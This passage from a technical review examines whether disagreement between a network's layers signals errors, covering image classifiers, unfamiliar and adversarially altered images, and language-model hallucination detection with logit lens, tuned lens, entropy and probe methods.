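Layers can also disagree about an unusual input that the network classifies correctly. For example, Meng and colleagues' network settled late on some pictures with cluttered backgrounds but still got them right. Late settling can even be normal for a whole type of image. In Murali and colleagues' tests, ResNet-18 networks told two handwritten digits apart with 99.5% accuracy and two Japanese characters with 98.3%, but the average prediction depth was 2.2 for the digits and 5 for the characters. A detector that flagged late settling at one fixed depth could flag many correct answers about the characters and hardly any about the digits.

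Such false alarms may therefore mostly affect particular groups of inputs, such as rare breeds or unusual handwriting, even when the overall false-alarm rate is low. Capelli and colleagues compare each image with the typical pattern for its predicted class, which would help if the whole class is unusual, but less if the image belongs to a small group within a class.

For unfamiliar inputs that belong to none of the network's classes, a flag is always appropriate. Aketi and colleagues showed their networks images from three other datasets, using the same two-layer vote as for ordinary errors. The table shows the share that the vote flagged:

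| Dataset and network | Ordinary errors | Tiny ImageNet | LSUN (scenes) | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 44% | 44% | 48% | 64% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 44% | 61% | 68% | 70% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 46% | 43% | 38% | 38% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 51% | 59% | 60% | 59% |

The vote accepted between 30% and 62% of the unfamiliar images. Even in the best case, it accepted 30% of house numbers as CIFAR-10 animals or vehicles. The two ResNets did better on unfamiliar images than on ordinary errors, but the VGG-16 for CIFAR-100 did worse.

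Layers can agree on a wrong class for an unfamiliar image. Each layer has to assign the image to one of the known classes. If a house number's activations are closest to those of trucks at one layer, they may well be closest to those of trucks at the next, because the next layer's input is the first one's output.

### Manipulated inputs

Aketi and colleagues also tested images that an attacker had altered to make the network give a wrong answer. In one test, the attacker took only the network's output into account. In the other, the attacker also took the auxiliary classifiers into account, with changes to the images of about the same average size. The detection rates were:

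| Dataset and network | Layers consulted | Attack on the output only | Attack on the auxiliary classifiers too |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 7 and 8 of 16 | 38% | 57% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 9 and 10 of 16 | 37% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 12 and 13 of 18 | 45% | 9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 31 and 32 of 34 | 43% | 14% |

The second attack nearly defeated the vote on both ResNets, but the vote caught more manipulated images than before on the VGG-16 for CIFAR-10. Aketi and colleagues do not explain the difference. Perhaps the second attack often succeeded only in part, because it had to change three answers instead of one without making larger changes to the image. If it changed the final answer and one inner vote but not the other, the two inner layers would disagree and the system would flag the image.

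How often the consulted layers agree on a wrong answer may depend on their position in the network. In the two VGG-16 networks, they are around the middle, while in the ResNets they are about 70% and 90% of the way through. Classifications based on layers near the output tend to match the output itself, so a change that makes one wrong may easily make the others wrong too. Four results from three types of network are too few to confirm this. Moving the two consulted layers within a single network and repeating both attacks would be a better test.

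Aketi and colleagues report that detection fell when they let the second attack change the images more, so the 57% is not evidence of a lasting defence either. They suggest training the auxiliary classifiers on manipulated images as well.

### Thresholds and layers chosen on other data

Designers usually choose a detector's threshold and layers using validation images that resemble the training data. If the detector later receives different images, such as blurrier photographs from a new camera, those choices may no longer work well.

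A larger share of accepted answers can be wrong even if the detector works as well as before. With Aketi and colleagues' vote, about 5% of the VGG-16 answers accepted on CIFAR-10 are wrong. If blur raised the network's error rate from 8% to 20% and the vote's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 13% of accepted answers would be wrong. That would be too many for a user who chose the detector to keep the share near 5%.

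Blur could also make the layers disagree more often about images that the network still classifies correctly. If the false-alarm rate also rose, from 6% to 20%, the system would flag 25% of all images, up from 9%, and only 35% of the flagged answers would be wrong. Odonnat and colleagues found that the best layer to probe moves earlier as images become more corrupted, which suggests that the choice of layers could become outdated too.

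Maniamfu and colleagues measured how much carrying such choices over to new data lowers classification accuracy, but not how it affects error detection. They chose the layers and two other settings on ten datasets and applied them to an eleventh, holding out each dataset in turn. Choosing all three on labelled images from the new dataset gave an accuracy 2.27 percentage points higher. The choice of layers accounted for 0.94 points of this difference. The largest part, 1.05 points, came from a setting that controls how much weight the layers' scores get. This setting had looked safe because small changes from its best value hardly affected validation accuracy.

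These losses removed most of the benefit of using several layers. Combining layers beat a classifier on the last layer by 1.52 points with settings chosen on the new dataset, but by only 0.61 points with settings carried over for both methods. The smaller lead could be due to chance, and it fell to 0.09 points without the satellite images of EuroSAT. Switching to a completely different dataset is a bigger change than switching cameras, so smaller changes may cause smaller losses. In its tests on other datasets, LogitDynamics avoided part of this problem only by training new auxiliary classifiers on labels from each dataset.

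A validation set can also be too similar to the training data from the start. Researchers often pick training and test pixels at random from the farmland image that Faghih and colleagues used. Nearly half of the test pixels are then right next to a training pixel and look almost the same. When Faghih and colleagues kept the two sets apart, the models' class-averaged F1 scores fell by 0.147 on average, and one model dropped from third place to eighth. A threshold chosen on such near-copies would probably also work less well on data kept apart from the training set, because the layers would rarely disagree about the near-copies.

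If the share of flagged inputs jumps from 9% to 25%, something has changed, but without labels it is unclear whether the network is making more errors or the detector is raising more false alarms. If the layers agree on the new errors, the share may not change. Checking the false-alarm rate requires labels from the new data. Estimating a rate of about 6% to within 2 percentage points takes roughly 540 correctly classified images. Measuring the detection rate as precisely takes far more labels, because it depends on misclassified images, which are rarer.

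## Do language models show the same signal?

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It picks each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more, rather than from a short list of classes like "banana" and "ice cream". It might answer a question about the capital of Australia with "Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra, a planned city", so anyone comparing layers has to decide which token to compare them at. Researchers also need a reference answer to tell whether the model is wrong, and often a second language model to judge whether a differently worded answer matches it. Many papers call such errors hallucinations.

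### Reading an answer from an inner layer

Most of these studies train no auxiliary classifiers to read the layers' answers. They use the logit lens, a method from 2020 that applies the model's own output matrix to a hidden representation. Each layer of a transformer adds an update to a running list of activations called the residual stream. If h_ℓ is that list after layer ℓ, then

final logits = W_U · LN(h_ℓ + all updates from later layers)

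where LN rescales the activations and W_U has one row of weights per token. The logit lens leaves out the later updates:

logits at layer ℓ = W_U · LN(h_ℓ)

LogitDynamics borrowed this idea for vision, with trained classifiers in place of W_U.

The lens can misread a layer because training fits W_U only to the last layer's activations. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the lens systematically gave some tokens too much probability and others too little. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, this bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. On the same measure, the outputs of a small and a large model from one family differed by only 0.0068 bits. In two other models, the lens often returned the input token at more than half the layers. A detector would count both effects as disagreement between layers, even on questions the model answers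 correctly.

Belrose and colleagues addressed the problem with a "tuned lens", which replaces h_ℓ with A_ℓh_ℓ + b_ℓ. They kept the model frozen and trained the matrix A_ℓ and the offset b_ℓ to make the resulting prediction match the model's final output as closely as possible. The tuned lens had much less bias, but learning to imitate the output could make it worse at revealing errors, as with auxiliary classifiers trained on a network's own answers.

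For multiple-choice questions, a simpler correction is to compare only the logits of the answer letters. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) reports that the top token in middle layers is often an ordinary word, so without this correction, inner layers would seem to disagree with the final output on almost every question. But the restriction also assigns an answer to layers that may not encode one yet.

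### Many layers have no answer yet

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, applied the restricted lens to four small models, using 100 four-option questions from each of four datasets. In each model, the answers changed abruptly from near-random to mostly settled, usually at the same layer for every dataset. For Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, this happened at layer 25:

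| Dataset | Accuracy before layer 25 | Accuracy from layer 25 | Final accuracy | Final answer's average rank just before layer 25 | Its average rank at layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QASC | 31% | 70% | 72% | 2.31 | 1.04 |
| MMLU-Pro | 23% | 58% | 61% | 2.52 | 1.09 |
| CommonsenseQA | 26% | 87% | 86% | 2.42 | 1.01 |
| SuperGPQA | 24% | 40% | 41% | 2.22 | 1.05 |

With four options, random guessing gives an accuracy of 25% and an average rank of 2.5. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found a similar jump in three models, including Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 16 of that model, the correct option still had a probability of 23%.

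With this pattern, an agreement score differs little between right and wrong answers. If the first 24 layers of Qwen3-4B match the final answer a quarter of the time by chance and the next 11 nearly always match it, agreement is about (6 + 11)/35 = 0.49, whether the answer is right or wrong.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal do not report results separately for right and wrong answers, but the SuperGPQA figures put an upper limit on how many errors layer disagreement could catch. Because the final answer's average rank at layer 25 was 1.05 over 100 questions, at most five final answers were not already ranked first at that layer. The model got 59 questions wrong, so flagging disagreement between layer 25 and the output would catch at most five of those errors.

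More disagreement between layers was possible in Llama-3.1-8B. At the layer where its answers changed most, the final answer's average rank was between 1.42 and 1.97, depending on the dataset. On SuperGPQA, accuracy fell from 41% to 32% in later layers, which looks like destructive overthinking, though 100 questions is a small sample.

### Counting the layers that agree

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the agreement score itself in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*. They asked four models true-or-false questions and measured the share of inner layers whose logit-lens answer matched the final answer. The models, from the Llama-2 and Mistral families, are now several generations old.

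The layers' raw predictions were badly biased. On one dataset, the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability above 90% whatever the question. Xie and colleagues therefore rebalanced each layer's predictions between the two answers. This correction suited their tests, where half the statements were true, but it would be harder to apply when the proportion of true statements is unknown.

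After rebalancing, wrong answers typically had lower agreement than right ones. In one puzzle about invented creatures, Mistral-7B had to work out whether Polly, a "jompus", was amenable, and it wrote out its reasoning many times. It followed the rules to the right answer in the version with the highest agreement, 0.875, but used a made-up rule and got the answer wrong in the version with the lowest, 0.656.

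However, prompting the models to reason step by step lowered the agreement between their layers even though it raised their accuracy. An agreement threshold chosen for direct answers could therefore flag too many step-by-step answers as likely errors.

Xie and colleagues then had each model answer every question 40 times and took a vote, giving more weight to answers with higher agreement. They compared this with weighting by the margin, the gap between the probabilities of the output's top two tokens. Averaged over the four models and four datasets, the accuracies were:

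| Weight of each vote | Step-by-step reasoning | Splitting the problem into simpler questions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 71.2% | 77.6% |
| Output margin | 71.8% | 78.2% |
| Layer agreement | 72.4% | 78.2% |
| Layer agreement, learned layer weights | 73.2% | 80.0% |

Plain agreement beat the margin by 0.6 points with one way of prompting and tied with the other. Learned weights helped more, but they required 500 labelled examples, which the margin did not use. Weights learned on one dataset worked almost as well on the other three, so the useful layers seem to be similar across these true-or-false tasks.

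### Distance between representations

Layers can also differ in their activations without differing in their answers. CoCoA, a method from Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, uses such differences to steer what the model writes. Where several next tokens are almost equally probable, CoCoA continues the text from each of them to get a few candidate passages. For each passage, it averages the activations over tokens at every layer in the middle third of the network. It then computes D, the average cosine distance between neighbouring layers, and picks the passage with the highest score:

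score = log(probability of the passage) − α × D

Suppose α is 2. A passage with a log-probability of −1.0 and a distance of 0.3 scores −1.6. Another with a log-probability of −1.2 and a distance of 0.1 scores −1.4, so CoCoA picks the second passage even though it is less probable. Other versions measure the distance to the last layer instead, or penalise improbable passages more heavily.

On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, one version of CoCoA raised Llama-3-8B's combined score for truthfulness and informativeness by 12.4 points over greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. It beat the strongest competing method by 1.6 points. Some of the 12.4 points could come from comparing whole passages, which greedy decoding never does, rather than from the distances. Running CoCoA with α = 0 isolates the effect of the distances.

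Subbalakshmi and colleagues also report p-values below 10⁻¹³ for the link between their scores and hallucination. But those scores include the passage's probability, so the link may partly reflect the model's output confidence.

Cosine distance is a poor measure of whether layers disagree about the answer. Suppose each layer has three activations. The first is the logit for "Canberra", the second is the logit for "Sydney", and the third affects neither. Layers with activations (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 6) both give Canberra the higher logit, but the cosine distance between them is 0.65. The distance between (1.1, 1, 0) and (1, 1.1, 0) is only 0.005, even though the higher logit changes from Canberra to Sydney.

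*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that looks for layers that reverse the previous layer's change to the token probabilities. If one layer raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.3 to 0.5 and the next lowers it to 0.35, the method blends the second layer's activations with those of the first. This raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 39.7% to 41.7% on one TruthfulQA test and from 71.6% to 72.7% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The gains suggest that some late reversals reduce accuracy, but the method corrects text as the model writes it and does not test whether reversals can identify wrong answers.

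### Uncertainty at each layer

*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measures how uncertain each layer's prediction is, regardless of which token is most likely. A transformer layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately. TriLens applies the logit lens to the output of each part and to the residual stream, then records the entropy of the three resulting probability distributions. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability. A small neural network uses the 84 to 126 entropy values for each answer to estimate whether the answer is wrong.

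Yang and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. The ROC areas ranged from 0.81 to 0.94. TriLens beat six other detectors in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

They also tested disagreement between layers directly, by measuring how far each layer's token probabilities were from the final ones. The table compares this with entropy. (The disagreement results appear to come from Llama-3-8B, because the TriLens scores reported beside them closely match that model's.)

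| Information given to the detector | HaluEval | SQuAD 2.0 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each layer's disagreement with the output | 0.762 | 0.854 | 0.893 | 0.868 |
| Entropy of the residual stream | 0.871 | 0.898 | 0.912 | 0.854 |
| All three entropies | 0.914 | 0.916 | 0.943 | 0.886 |
| All three entropies and disagreement | 0.916 | 0.917 | 0.942 | 0.886 |

Disagreement detected wrong answers much better than chance, but adding it to the three entropies barely improved detection. The fairest comparison is between the top two rows, which both use one number per layer. Entropy did better on three datasets, and disagreement did better on TriviaQA. Disagreement between the attention and feedforward parts of the same layer was no more useful, adding about 0.001 on average across the 12 combinations.

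Much of the signal may also be available at the output. For Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, the entropy of the last layer alone had an ROC area of 0.834, compared with 0.854 for the residual stream at all layers. Inner layers mattered more on SQuAD 2.0, where the best single layer was in the first half of the network and scored 0.754, against 0.898 for all layers.

These results may not carry over to ordinary error detection, which concerns answers the model itself generates. Yang and colleagues fed each answer to the model instead of having it generate one, and for HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0 they used the datasets' own labels. A model might be uncertain at many layers when it processes a wrong answer it would never have generated.

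### Training a probe to predict correctness

A probe can also predict whether an answer is correct directly from a single layer's activations. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained such linear probes on answers that four models generated across ten datasets. The signal was usually strongest in the middle to later layers and at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

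The probe's performance depended heavily on which token it used. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, its ROC area rose from 0.71 at the last token of the response to 0.85 at the answer itself, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on output probabilities. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gap was smaller, with 0.83 for the probe and 0.79 for output probabilities. The choice of token would also matter when measuring layer agreement, because layers might agree on the closing words of a response while disagreeing on the answer.

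The probes transferred poorly. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it usually beat chance but rarely beat the output probabilities. The main exceptions were pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Even these results overstate how well the probes transferred, because the measure gave full credit to probes that ranked right and wrong answers in reverse. Someone using such a probe on a new task would need labels to know it was reversed.

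A probe that predicts errors well shows that one layer contains signs of error, but it doesn't show that layers disagree. It also requires answers labelled right or wrong and a choice of layer.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, found that the best layer for detecting hallucinations was consistently an intermediate one, but its position varied between models and datasets. They select the layer by its intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of variables needed to describe how activations differ between examples. For instance, points along a curved wire in a room have an intrinsic dimension of 1. To estimate it, they divide each example's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, the logarithm of this ratio averages 1/d, so an average of 0.1 indicates about ten dimensions.

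The intrinsic dimension often peaked in the middle of the network and again near the output. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first peak reflects meaning and the second reflects the wording of the next token. Their rule picks the first peak that is more than a brief pause in a continuing rise.

The obvious alternative is to train a probe on every layer and keep the one with the lowest loss on validation data. The average ROC areas were:

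| Model and task | First peak | Lowest validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, questions | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, questions | 0.853 | 0.846 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, summaries | 0.608 | 0.591 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, summaries | 0.771 | 0.712 |

The rule made little difference for questions but helped with summaries. It also took about 10 seconds instead of 30, though training the final probe still requires labels.

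Wang and colleagues improved detection further by reading the activations at the end of the first sentence. When asked whether two film directors had the same nationality, the Llama model began with "No", then rambled and concluded that the answer was yes. The activations at the end of such a response may carry little information about the model's first answer.

### Errors that a model repeats

Some errors are hard to detect because the model makes them every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 randomly sampled answers all have the same meaning as the model's wrong main answer. For example, one model always named aluminum as the lightest widely used structural metal, a mistake that also appears on many websites. The right answer is magnesium.

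Tan and colleagues counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

All four types of detector they tested did worse on self-consistent errors. The ROC areas for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, were:

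| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Variation in meaning between samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on one layer | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe on one layer, with a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The third detector fails almost by definition, since these errors do not vary between samples. The probe's decline is more informative because it means that even the best layer's activations differ less between self-consistent errors and right answers.

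The last row adds evidence from a second model, which is given the first model's answer. A probe on the second model's activations produces another error score, and the detector takes a weighted average of the two scores. This works because different models often make different self-consistent errors. Other models shared between 5% and 29% of Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors, depending on the model and dataset. Larger second models helped most, perhaps because they can answer more questions correctly. But even Llama-3.2-3B, which is smaller than Qwen2.5-7B, raised the detector's ROC area on SciQ from 0.825 to 0.845.

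Consistency across samples does not imply consistency across layers. For a one-token answer, sampling depends only on the output probabilities. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature that squares these probabilities and rescales them. If the output gave aluminum 0.95 and magnesium 0.05, all 15 samples would be "aluminum" 96% of the time, even if every middle layer favoured magnesium. Conversely, if every layer including the last gave aluminum 0.6 and magnesium 0.4, the layers would agree completely, but all 15 samples would be "aluminum" less than 1% of the time.

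Tan and colleagues did not test whether layers tend to agree on self-consistent errors. The results for Qwen3-4B are discouraging, because nearly all its wrong answers on SuperGPQA already ranked first eleven layers before the end. A direct test would compare layer agreement on self-consistent errors with layer agreement on right answers that the model repeats just as reliably. The model would appear equally certain of both groups when sampled, so any difference in layer agreement would be information that sampling cannot provide.
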